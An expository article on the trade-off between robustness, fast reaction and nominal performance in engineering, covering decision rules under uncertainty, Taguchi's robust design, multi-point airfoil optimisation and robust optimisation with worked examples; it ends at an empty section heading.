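# Robustness and Fast Reaction to the Unexpected in Engineering, and Their Trade-off with Optimal Performance

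## Optimising for a forecast or preparing for surprise

Robustness and fast reaction are two ways engineers prepare a system for conditions that differ from the forecast. Both usually reduce performance below what the system could reach if its designer knew next year's load, weather or traffic and fitted the system closely to it. They do so because they require capacity that mostly stands idle, settings that suit no single condition perfectly, or people and instruments to watch for trouble. This trade-off arises wherever someone has to commit to a design before seeing the conditions it will meet.

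Factories show this trade-off. *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) compares the assembly line with the job shop. An assembly line is efficient, but its fixed sequence of machines handles only a small number of very similar processes. A job shop groups general-purpose machines by function, and workers send each piece along the route it needs. It can take unplanned orders, but it is less efficient, its machinery is expensive, and running it typically takes highly skilled people. Which factory is better depends on what customers will order and how sure the owner is about that.

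### The terms

Suppose a town needs a pumping station to clear storm water (all figures for it are invented). Its engineers design it using a forecast of the storms it will face. *Nominal performance* is how well the station works when conditions match the forecast exactly, and the *nominal optimum* is the design with the best nominal performance. A *surprise* is a condition that differs from the forecast.

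*Robustness* is the ability to keep working acceptably, without changing, across conditions that the engineers considered in advance. Pumps that run tolerably well at many flow rates would add robustness. The *uncertainty set* is the range of conditions or errors against which engineers protect the design, such as inflow up to 20 per cent above the forecast. *Margin* is capacity beyond what the forecast conditions require. The *price of robustness* is the nominal performance that the town gives up for this protection. Researchers have measured it for several practical problems.

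*Resilience* is the ability to keep working, or to recover, by changing what the system does, and it can extend to events that nobody considered in advance. A crew with portable pumps and the authority to close a road would give the town some resilience. *Reaction time* runs from the start of an event to the moment the response takes effect, and *recovery time* runs from a failure to the return of normal service. If the water rises in twenty minutes and the crew needs forty, the pumps will not prevent the flood, though they may shorten the recovery. *Brittleness* is a sudden collapse of performance when conditions pass the limit a system was designed for. The station is brittle because it works normally until water reaches its motors and then stops.

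Writers use terms such as "robust" and "resilient" differently. *Military Strategy in a Complex World* (Albino, Friedman and colleagues, 2016) sorts systems by how they respond to stress: a fragile system breaks, a robust one withstands the damage, a resilient one is damaged and recovers, and an anticipatory one avoids the harm. Under this scheme, a system must be damaged before it can count as resilient. David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, uses "resilience" to mean a capacity to adapt when events go beyond what was planned for. This wider sense, which includes changing course before anything breaks, suits engineering better, since much of the point of reacting quickly is to avoid damage.

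### Three kinds of surprise

Rainfall varies from year to year, and a town with long records can calculate by how much. A value within a known range like this is the mildest kind of surprise. The economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for such calculable contingencies, which *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) describes as ones people could insure against. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can do the calculation but somebody still has to decide.

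The engineers may also have the wrong model. Perhaps they have the rainfall right but misjudge how fast the ground sheds water, because a developer has since paved the hillside. More rainfall data will not reveal that mistake. Other fields have long had the same worry. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes how Haavelmo, who gave economists a probabilistic structure for their models in the early 1940s, struggled to formalise what it means for decisions that a model can at most approximate reality.

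Models also leave out some events entirely. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein writes about these as a practitioner of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the odds of each. Epstein uses "unexampled event" in three senses. It may be something nobody had ever thought of. It may be a combination of seemingly unrelated events and practices that suddenly produces a startling state, as happened to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Or it may be an event that analysts thought of but set aside because it had never happened and looked so improbable. The model could have included this last kind of event, but the analysts didn't pay it enough attention.

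Epstein thinks well-run systems are especially exposed to rare conditions. The idea comes from Herb Hecht, a colleague on a risk study of the space shuttle's engine software. Hecht argued that in a well-tested program, code that seldom runs has a higher failure rate than code that runs all the time, because testing has already removed the faults from the common paths. The remaining failures come disproportionately from rare conditions and have worse consequences. Epstein believes the same holds for process plants and nuclear facilities. This is plausible, but Epstein bases it on experience and gives no failure data from plants.

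Engineers can calculate how often one pump in a system fails and install a spare. But Short points out that when parts of the system depend closely on one another, the probability of failure and the seriousness of its consequences may grow in unknown ways. For example, if the pump and its spare share a power line, an ordinary, well-documented fault in the line can disable both, a possibility the station's engineers may never have considered.

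### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this choice in its best-known form when arguing about how governments should regulate health and safety. *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them how to bounce back. Wildavsky's example is a drug industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

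The case for resilience depends mostly on how much people know in advance. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, people can prevent a harm only if they know what it is, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists, and can apply the remedy without making things worse. Coping with harm after it occurs takes much less foresight, but it requires a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and organisational capacity, that people can apply to problems they did not foresee. For the town, anticipation is a flood wall and resilience is a trained crew with money and equipment. The wall is the better purchase if the water comes where the engineers expected it and rises no higher than they expected.

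On Short's reading, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where change is highly predictable and people know well what to do about it. Where either condition is missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a mistaken precaution can do harm and uses up resources that people will need later. He listed the requirements of anticipation as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". He still accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

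Short agreed with much of this but thought the conclusion was overstated. He pointed out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through careful monitoring, and that some of this monitoring might never have happened if governments had not been more active in anticipating hazards than Wildavsky wanted. Resilience therefore partly depends on anticipation. Short also objected that a gain in total safety is little comfort to people injured by someone else's trial and error.

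The harder problem for engineers is that a system has to survive a failure before they can use what it teaches them. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks, since a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt to new dangers. The rule works for a town with forty small pumps, where the crew can lose one and learn from it, but not for a single large dam. Short asks whether the biosphere has tipping points beyond which it cannot recover. Many machines do, and for those, engineers must rely more on prevention even when the forecast is poor.

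### Five decision rules

Both strategies have their place, but engineers must still decide how much nominal performance to give up for either. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this choice, and by 1951 there were enough of them for the mathematician Milnor to study them axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*. Five rules cover most of what engineers do.

Suppose the town has three candidate designs. The tuned station has pumps sized for the forecast storm. The robust one has larger pumps and wider channels. The fast-reacting one has smaller pumps, more sensors, and a crew that can reroute water at short notice. The payoffs are invented, on a scale where 50 is worth half as much as 100. The last four columns are calculated from the first three.

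| Design | Forecast holds | Mild surprise | Severe surprise | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value at 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | Expected value at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Robust | 88 | 85 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| Fast-reacting | 94 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 91.2 | 84.8 |

The simplest rule is to choose the design that does best under the forecast, which is the tuned station, with a nominal performance of 100. The robust station scores 12 points lower and the fast-reacting one 6 points lower. Planners have often worked close to this rule. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reports that environmental planners generally represented future change by a single best guess and then considered uncertainty around it.

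The maximin rule does not use the forecast. The engineer finds the worst payoff for each design and chooses the design whose worst payoff is highest. Here the worst payoffs are 0, 20 and 50, so the town builds the fast-reacting station. Abraham Wald, whose general theory of statistical decisions appeared in papers such as *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), adapted the rule from game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that the decision maker acts cautiously by treating nature as an adversary.

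Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares regrets instead of payoffs. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calculates a design's regret in each condition by subtracting its payoff from the best payoff any design achieves in that condition. The best payoffs here are 100, 85 and 50, so the tuned station has regrets of 0, 25 and 50, the robust one 12, 0 and 30, and the fast-reacting one 6, 15 and 0. The engineer chooses the design with the smallest maximum regret, which is again the fast-reacting station, at 15. The slides recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact.

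Maximin and regret favour the same station in this case, but they can disagree. If the tuned station's payoff under the forecast rose from 100 to 150 and nothing else changed, the worst payoffs would stay the same, so an engineer using maximin would still build the fast-reacting station. But that station's regret when the forecast holds would now be 56, while the tuned station's largest regret would be 50, so an engineer using regret would switch to the tuned station. Regret takes account of what the town forgoes in good years, which maximin ignores, but it also makes each design's score depend on which other designs are on the list.

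Theories of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* summarises them, assume a person with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to compute the best one. Herbert Simon objected that real people have none of these. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) proposed that they set an aspiration level, a payoff that is good enough, and take the first option that reaches it. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare them all. The aspiration level rises if good options prove easy to find and falls if they prove scarce. Simon later called this approach satisficing.

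If the town requires at least 80 both under the forecast and in a mild surprise, only the robust station qualifies. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the town lowers it to 70, the fast-reacting station also qualifies, and the town takes whichever of the two it examines first. McPhail and colleagues describe a variant that counts the conditions in which a design is acceptable. At a threshold of 80, the robust station is acceptable in two of the three conditions and each of the others in one. At 50, the fast-reacting station is acceptable in all three and ranks first.

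The remaining rule, highest expected value, is the only one of the five that uses probabilities. The engineer multiplies each payoff by the probability of its condition and adds up the results. If the forecast holds with probability 0.9, a mild surprise has probability 0.08 and a severe one 0.02, the tuned station scores 90 + 4.8 + 0 = 94.8 and beats the fast-reacting one, at 91.2. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the fast-reacting station wins by 84.8 to 82.0. Two engineers who accept the same payoffs and rule can therefore recommend different designs, at least partly because they disagree about how likely surprise is.

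The point at which the choice flips is easy to find. The tuned station gains 6 points over the fast-reacting one when the forecast holds, loses 10 in a mild surprise and loses 50 in a severe one. The fast-reacting station is therefore the better of the two whenever

6 × P(forecast) < 10 × P(mild) + 50 × P(severe).

If the probability of a mild surprise is 20 per cent, the probability of a severe one has to exceed 5 per cent; if it is 8 per cent, the threshold is about 8.4 per cent. The robust station scores best when mild surprises are common and severe ones almost unknown. With a 60 per cent chance of no surprise, a 40 per cent chance of a mild one and no chance of a severe one, it scores 86.8, higher than both the others.

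In real planning problems, too, the choice of rule sometimes changes the ranking. McPhail and colleagues applied a range of rules to water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river, and explained why rankings agree in some situations and diverge in others. One earlier comparison they review found that three different approaches gave similar results, while another found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option ranked first. They are mainly concerned with what they call deep uncertainty, where the parties can list plausible futures but do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely each one is. Expected value is then hard to use unless someone assumes the probabilities. Treating the three conditions as equally likely, for instance, would favour the fast-reacting station by a wide margin, but only because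 it gives a severe surprise a probability of one in three.

All five rules also need the table. Someone has to list the conditions and fill in a payoff for every design under each condition, and a wrong model makes those payoffs wrong. The table has no column for a storm that nobody thought of. The engineers could add a column headed "something else", but they would then have to guess how well a crew copes with an event that no one can describe.

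## Robust design: making performance insensitive to variation

All five rules choose from a list of finished designs. Engineers can often do better by changing a design so that the same surprise does less harm. Robust design does this mostly for variation within a known range, such as clay that differs between batches or an aircraft that flies slightly faster than planned. Its best-known form comes from Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer with a background in telecommunications. American companies adopted his methods in the 1980s. *Robust design as a team sport* (Goetz, Campean and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as the basis for much of the research since.

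### The loss function

A factory normally accepts a part if its measurement lies within certain limits, so a part barely inside the limits counts as much as a perfect one. Taguchi instead counted a loss for any distance from the target. If y is the measured value, m the target and k a constant that converts squared distance into money, the loss is

L = k(y − m)².

ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* describes this as a loss in quality or customer satisfaction. Since parts vary, the engineer needs the average loss. Suppose the parts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. Each part's distance from the target is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target. Squaring that sum and averaging over all parts makes the cross term vanish, which leaves

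E[L] = k(σ² + (μ − m)²).

With k = 2, a design whose mean is on target and whose σ is 3 has an average loss of 2 × 9 = 18. A design whose mean is off target by 1 but whose σ is 1 has an average loss of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If the engineer can move the second design's mean onto the target without increasing its spread, its loss falls to 2. The first design can't be improved this way, because all of its loss comes from spread.

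### Running the experiment

Taguchi's method begins by dividing the inputs into control factors, which an engineer can set, and noise factors, which vary in use. For an office copier, PCI Magazine's *Parameter Design Advocated by Taguchi (Two-Array)* gives the technician's adjustments as control factors and the humidity of the office as a noise factor. The engineer looks for control settings at which humidity hardly affects performance. This requires varying the noise factors on purpose, which is usually possible in a laboratory even if it isn't in an office.

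They then list combinations of control settings in an inner array and combinations of noise conditions in an outer array. They test every row of the inner array under every row of the outer array, which is why statisticians call the arrangement crossed. In a well-known example from 1987, Byrne and Taguchi wanted a rubber connector to grip a nylon tube firmly. They tried nine combinations of four control factors under eight combinations of three noise factors, which took 72 tests instead of the 648 needed to test every combination.

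Orthogonal arrays reduce the number of experiments needed. They are lists of test runs in which every pair of settings for any two factors appears equally often, so the effects of the other factors average out when comparing the settings of one factor. Some of Taguchi's arrays are related to the fractional designs of classical statistics. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* traces that field to Ronald Fisher's work in the early 1920s.

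For each row of control settings, the experimenters calculate a signal-to-noise ratio from the results under all the noise conditions. When the quantity has a target value, the usual ratio is

10 log₁₀(μ²/σ²),

which rises as the spread shrinks relative to the mean. The engineer first chooses the control settings with the highest ratio. Then the engineer finds an adjustment factor, a setting that moves the mean but leaves the ratio alone, and uses it to bring the mean to the target. Spread comes first because it is usually harder to fix. Only if the product still varies too much does the engineer pay for better materials or tighter tolerances.

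### Tiles and circuits

Raghu Kackar of AT&T Bell Laboratories retold the classic example in 1985. In 1953 the Ina Tile Company in Japan knew that uneven temperatures in its kiln made its tiles come out in different sizes. Controlling the temperature would have raised costs, so the company experimented with the clay instead. Raising the lime content from 1 to 5 per cent made the tiles much less sensitive to the uneven temperatures and, without changing the kiln, cut the variation in size by a factor of ten.

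Kackar had also worked on an early American trial at Bell Laboratories, led by Madhav Phadke and reported in 1983. The team ran 18 experiments to study nine settings of a process that etched contact windows, the tiny holes through which metal reaches the layers beneath it in an integrated circuit. The new settings cut the variance of window size to about a quarter of its former value, the number of windows that failed to open to about a third, and processing time to half.

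Neither company appears to have given up nominal performance. In a perfectly even kiln, many clay recipes would produce a tile of the right size, because the company could correct for shrinkage by changing the mould. Choosing the least sensitive of these recipes sacrifices no nominal performance, though the company must pay for the experiment and perhaps some lime. But both comparisons are between a new process and an old one that nobody had shown to be nominally optimal, and a process that isn't optimal can improve in nominal performance and robustness at once. Companies are also more likely to publicise experiments that worked.

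### The statisticians' objections

Many statisticians liked Taguchi's aim but objected to his methods. *Taguchi's parameter design* (Nair, Abraham and colleagues, 1992) sets out the dispute in a panel discussion that included George Box and John Nelder.

One objection to Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratios, raised by León, Shoemaker and Kackar (1987) in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment*, is that he maximised them in practice although his stated goal was to minimise average squared loss. A contributor to the paper's published discussion agreed that the two aims coincide only under certain assumptions about the loss and the process.

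For example, suppose the target is 10, design A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and design B has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. Both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. If the engineer can bring B to the target by halving every value, its standard deviation also halves, matching A's. But if the engineer can only subtract 10 from every value, B keeps its standard deviation of 2 and its average loss is four times A's. León and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the measure to suit the adjustment. Box argued in 1988 for transforming the data, such as by taking logarithms, so that spread no longer depends on the mean, and then studying the two separately.

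Another criticism of crossed arrays is that they use tests to gather the wrong information. Suppose an engineer has three control factors and two noise factors, each with two settings, and can run only 16 tests. A crossed experiment would try four combinations of control settings under four noise conditions. Four combinations are too few to distinguish the effect of one control factor from the joint effect of the other two. The critics preferred a combined array, which varies all five factors in a single design and tests 16 of the 32 possible combinations. If joint effects of three or more factors are negligible, those 16 tests can separate the individual effect of each factor and the joint effect of each pair.

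The engineer can then fit an equation to the results, an approach that Myers, Khuri and Vining (1992), in *Response Surface Alternatives to the Taguchi Robust Parameter Design Approach*, offered as a replacement. With one control setting x and one noise factor z, it might be

y = a + bx + (c + dx)z.

If z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and measurement error is small, the product's performance has mean a + bx and standard deviation |c + dx|. With c = 4 and d = −2, setting x = 2 cancels the effect of the noise z. The equation shows both which setting is robust and why, which a single ratio cannot do.

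Phadke and other defenders replied that engineers should choose what they measure so that control factors mostly act independently, then test the predicted best settings in a confirmation run. They also distrusted settings that depend on delicate joint effects, since these may not carry over from the laboratory to the factory. The advice is sensible, but if a confirmation run fails, the engineer still has to find out which joint effect made the prediction wrong. In practice, the critics' tools have largely prevailed. Goetz and colleagues report that model-based methods supported by response surfaces, often combined with simulation, are now widely used and partly overcome the limits of Taguchi's experimental approach.

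### Wings for one speed or many

In a study for NASA, *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) consider Taguchi's methods most practical when engineers can adjust average performance at negligible cost, as a tile maker can with a new mould. Wing designers cannot do this because they have no target drag to return to. Lower drag is always better, and a shape that reduces it at one speed may increase it at another.

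Hicks and Vanderplaats ran into this in 1977. Padula and Li, in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, recount that minimising an airfoil's drag at Mach 0.75, or 75 per cent of the speed of sound, increased it at nearby speeds such as Mach 0.70. (An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing.)

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) showed how this happens by optimising a standard test airfoil, the RAE 2822, for Mach 0.74. This cut its drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. The optimisation added a slight bump halfway along the upper surface and flattened the part in front of it, so at Mach 0.74 the air slowed gradually and no shock wave formed. But at lower speeds the flattened part produced a strong shock, and drag was considerably higher than on the original airfoil. Above Mach 0.74, air sped up past the bump into a strong shock, and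 drag rose quickly.

Adding a second speed produced a second bump. When Drela used four speeds, from Mach 0.68 to 0.76, the result looked like an attractive improvement on the original, but small bumps remained at all four shock positions. The effect was more striking on an airfoil for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft. Optimising it for six flight conditions produced six bumps, and drag rose between those conditions. Drela blamed how the designer had posed the problem, because the optimiser had solved that problem correctly.

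Drela suspected that the number of conditions has to grow with the number of shape variables. Li and colleagues proved a version of this. With m variables and fixed speeds, a designer needs at least m + 1 speeds to avoid overfitting to them. With fewer, some small change to the supposed optimum shape would noticeably reduce drag at another speed while leaving it almost unchanged at all the chosen speeds.

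Since each extra speed means more computing, they looked for ways to manage with four speeds and 20 variables. Their own method required a similar percentage cut in drag at every chosen speed at each step. Starting from a simple symmetrical airfoil, it produced smooth shapes and reduced average drag between Mach 0.7 and 0.8 by about 70 per cent. Ordinary four-speed optimisation achieved 81 per cent but overfitted, leaving dips in drag at the chosen speeds. A third method, which shifted the speeds at random at each step, avoided this and achieved 83 per cent, so robustness did not require the smaller reduction that their own method produced. The percentages are so large partly because the starting airfoil suited these conditions poorly, and the simulation also left out the air's viscosity.

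Making the wing robust increased drag at some speeds when Li and colleagues halved the lift it had to produce. The original airfoil was then almost optimal at the lower speeds, so no shape could reduce drag at every speed. The robust design had slightly more drag around Mach 0.73 and much less between Mach 0.75 and 0.80.

None of these figures compares a robust wing directly with the best possible wing for a single speed, which is what the price of robustness requires. A few other studies come closer:

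- In a Purdue master's thesis, *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, designing for uncertain speed brought no gain at the design condition but reduced drag by at least 32 per cent at others.
- For an aircraft with strut-supported wings, *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of a Truss-Braced-Wing Aircraft* (2022) found that wings optimised for two or three conditions performed about as well at cruise as the single-condition wing. The two-condition wing still had a poor result elsewhere.
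- *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025) found a conflict between two cruise conditions. Its compromise wings had 45 to 50 counts less drag at one (a count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient) and the same or slightly more at the other.

A design can be made robust with little loss of performance when many shapes perform almost equally well. In *Aerospace Applications of Optimization under Uncertainty*, Padula, Gumbert and Li found this for a flexible wing whose dimensions varied in manufacture. Requiring the wing to meet its limits on payload, trim and flexing with higher probability changed the design substantially but had rather little effect on its lift-to-drag ratio.

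The same researchers describe a light aircraft frame in which protection against variation added substantial weight. The lightest design weighed 125.6 newtons and had a 51 per cent chance of keeping the floor from moving too far in a crash with varying speed and load. Raising that chance to 77 per cent increased the weight by 13 per cent, to 142.1 newtons. But the calculated chance of keeping acceleration survivable fell from 77 to 51 per cent, because the optimiser had to protect only the floor movement against variation. The acceleration figure for the lighter frame is probably too favourable, since the calculation is unreliable when the floor hits the fuselage. Even so, a design can be robust in the respect the engineers specified but less robust in another that matters as much.

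### Trade-offs built into the layout

All these methods adjust dimensions within an existing layout. *Functional Trade-offs in the Mechanical Design of Integrated Products* (Sigurdarson, Eifler and Ebro, 2019) argues that the layout itself limits both performance and robustness. Manufacturers like one part to do several jobs because it saves money and space, but two of those jobs may require opposite changes to the same dimension.

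A thicker catch on a medicine bottle's snap-on cap holds the cap on more securely but makes it harder to open. Suppose the cap stays on only when the catch is at least 1.9 millimetres thick, and patients can open it only when the catch is at most 2.1. The factory must then keep the thickness within a range of 0.2 millimetres. Requiring a more secure cap raises the minimum thickness, and requiring one that is easier to open lowers the maximum, so better performance leaves less room for variation.

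Sigurdarson and colleagues find three ways to handle such a trade-off. A designer can accept it, and either control the thickness more tightly or relax one of the requirements. A designer can also optimise around it by adjusting other dimensions to improve performance or reduce sensitivity. The third option is to redesign the product, either by giving each job its own part or by changing the mechanism so that both jobs benefit from the same change in thickness. Only redesign removes the conflict, but it becomes harder as development goes on, and giving every job its own part has drawbacks. Sharing a part can make a product both better and more robust when the two jobs favour the same dimension.

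Goetz and colleagues see the problem growing in tightly packed products such as medical devices and wearables, where every part affects several functions. Formal optimisation helps little there because it largely leaves out design options outside its model. Engineers often go through extra rounds of redesign and specify narrower tolerances, which brings back the expensive control over variation that Ina Tile had avoided.

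## Robust optimisation: protecting a design against a stated range of errors

Taguchi's methods reduce the average harm that variation does. But breaking some limits even once could bring down a roof or black out a city, so a good average is not enough. Robust optimisation is a family of mathematical methods for finding the best design that respects its limits under every error in a stated uncertainty set. Before building anything, engineers can solve the problem with and without this protection to calculate how much performance it sacrifices.

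### The robust counterpart

Engineers pose many design problems as linear programs, in which the cost and the constraints are weighted sums. They choose quantities x₁ to xₙ that minimise the cost while satisfying constraints such as

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are data, such as the yield of a process, and an ordinary optimisation uses the best estimate of each. The cheapest solution typically leaves no slack in at least one constraint, because slack there would cost money. A small error in the wrong direction is then enough to violate that constraint.

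To form the robust counterpart, the engineer requires each constraint to hold for every combination of coefficients in the uncertainty set. This is the same as requiring

estimated left-hand side + largest increase the set allows ≤ b.

The added term is a margin, but its size depends on the design. The optimiser can shrink it by choosing a design that relies less on quantities that are hard to predict, whereas a flat margin of, say, 20 per cent can't be reduced this way.

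An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many combinations, so a computer can't check them one by one. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes two ways around this. If the set has a simple shape, the engineer can use a mathematical result called duality to replace the search for the worst case with a few extra variables and constraints. Otherwise, the engineer first solves the problem for the best estimate alone, then looks for the errors that damage that solution most, adds them to a list of cases the design must survive, and solves again. Often only a few rounds are needed.

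The basic method assumes that the engineer fixes every decision before the true data are known, allows no constraint violation when the data fall inside the uncertainty set, and is responsible for the consequences only in that case.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a lorry has to carry 100 crates, each estimated to weigh 10 kilograms, though any crate may be up to 1 kilogram heavier or lighter. The estimated load is 1,000 kilograms. The extra capacity the lorry needs depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

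The simplest set is a box, which Soyster proposed in 1973. It allows every coefficient to take its worst value at the same time, so the lorry needs another 100 kilograms of capacity. The robust counterpart is still a linear program, so it is easy to solve. But if the weights vary independently, the chance that all 100 crates are as heavy as possible is negligible, and the owner pays for capacity that will almost certainly never be used. Few researchers took up Soyster's idea until the late 1990s, though control engineers developed a similar one for feedback controllers in the meantime.

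Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, used an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners of the box where everything goes wrong together. If dⱼ is the largest error in coefficient j, the extra capacity is

Ω √((d₁x₁)² + … + (dₙxₙ)²),

where the engineer chooses the safety parameter Ω. For the lorry, the square root is 10 kilograms, so with Ω = 3 it needs another 30 kilograms instead of 100. The square root turns the linear program into a conic quadratic program, which is somewhat harder but which computers can still solve efficiently.

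Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim found a way to keep the problem linear in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their set lets at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients in a constraint take their worst values while the rest stay at their estimates. Γ is called the budget of uncertainty. The extra capacity is the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼxⱼ, assuming that no xⱼ is negative. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to n gives Soyster's box. With Γ = 30, the lorry again needs 30 kilograms. Duality turns this sum into the smallest possible value of

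Γq + p₁ + … + pₙ, with q + pⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ for every j,

where q and the p's are extra variables that can't be negative. For the crates, the best choice is q = 1 with every p at 0, which gives 30. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, point out that the size of an ellipsoid is also a budget of uncertainty, since it too lets the designer exchange performance for protection.

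In practice nearly every crate will differ from its estimate, not just 30 of them. The lorry is usually safe anyway because light crates offset heavy ones. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent, stay within their ranges and are as likely to be high as low, the chance of violating the constraint is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

To prove the bound for the lorry, let z₁ to zₙ be the errors in kilograms, each between −1 and 1. The lorry is overloaded only if they add up to more than Γ. For any positive number θ, the probability of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average of e^(θ(z₁ + … + zₙ)). Because the errors are independent, this average is the product of n separate averages, and because they are symmetrical, each of these is at most e^(θ²/2). The probability is therefore at most e^(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is smallest when θ = Γ/n, which gives the bound e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

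For 100 crates and Γ = 30, the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1 per cent. The same reasoning gives a bound of exp(−Ω²/2) for the ellipsoid, which is also about 1.1 per cent at Ω = 3. Both bounds are cautious, since the true chance of overloading the lorry is below one in a million if the weights are spread evenly over their range.

The bound also explains why protection sacrifices the most performance when each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, Γ has to be about three times the square root of n, which is 96 of 1,000 coefficients or 30 of 100. With nine or fewer, Γ has to cover them all, as in Soyster's box, because so few errors can't be relied on to cancel.

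### An antenna, a truss and 90 test problems

In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) tried the method on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. Its response to a signal from any direction is the sum of the rings' responses, each multiplied by a weight the engineer chooses. The response had to stay between 0.9 and 1 for signals arriving within 13 degrees of the antenna's axis. The sidelobe level, which is the strongest response to unwanted signals from well off to the side, had to be as low as possible.

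No physical device has exactly the weight its designer specified, so the researchers multiplied each weight by a small random error and calculated the sidelobe level 100 times. They built both robust designs for errors of up to 0.1 per cent.

| Design | Sidelobe level with no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
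| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The nominal optimum is useless as an antenna because it depends on enormous contributions from the rings cancelling almost exactly. Errors of 0.1 per cent can produce a response of 536 only if the magnitudes of those contributions add up to more than half a million, although the contributions are supposed to cancel to a total of no more than 1. The ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level 3.6 times the nominal 0.018, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved the nominal level. An experienced designer might have avoided the problem more simply by limiting the size of the weights.

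Both robust designs also withstood errors 20 times larger than those they were built for, although the ellipsoidal design then went outside its required range by up to 0.009. The box design gave complete protection in these trials, but its sidelobe level was about 70 per cent higher than the ellipsoidal design's.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's second example is a truss, a frame of thin bars, fixed at one end and carrying a load. They wanted the stiffest frame for a given total weight of bars, and measured stiffness by compliance, which is lower for a stiffer frame. They scaled compliance so that the nominal optimum had a value of 1.000 under the planned load. A stray load only 1 per cent as large could raise this to 17, because the optimiser had put material only where it helped carry the planned load, and almost nothing resisted a push from another direction.

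The robust version used the same 12 joints as the nominal truss, but its uncertainty set also included stray loads of up to 10 per cent of the planned load. Compliance under the planned load rose by about 0.2 per cent, to 1.002, while the worst compliance over the whole set fell from more than 3,360 to 1.003.

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, a 2000 study by the same researchers, examined how common such fragility is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems for optimisation software. The researchers assumed that a coefficient such as −8.598819 was a measurement and so uncertain, while a simple one such as 1 was probably exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent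 of its limit. For one constraint in the problem PILOT4, the worst possible violation was 450 per cent.

Making the solutions robust to errors of 0.1 per cent never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent, which surprised the two researchers. Like the flexible wing described earlier, these problems seem to have many solutions that perform almost equally well, and some of them are far less sensitive to errors.

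Bertsimas and Sim found larger losses in the knapsack problem, a standard exercise in which they chose from 200 items of uncertain weight to maximise the value of a load. Full protection against overload reduced that value by 5.5 per cent. Accepting a chance of overload below 0.6 per cent reduced the loss to 1.54 per cent, because errors in the 200 weights largely cancel out.

They also protected PILOT4 against errors of 2 per cent, which worsened the objective value by about 7 per cent. These errors are 20 times larger than those in the NETLIB result, so the two figures don't conflict. But most of PILOT4's constraints have few uncertain coefficients, so accepting a small chance of violation recovers little of that loss. An engineer can't assume that robustness will reduce performance only slightly because it did so for 90 other problems.

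### Shared causes and events outside the set

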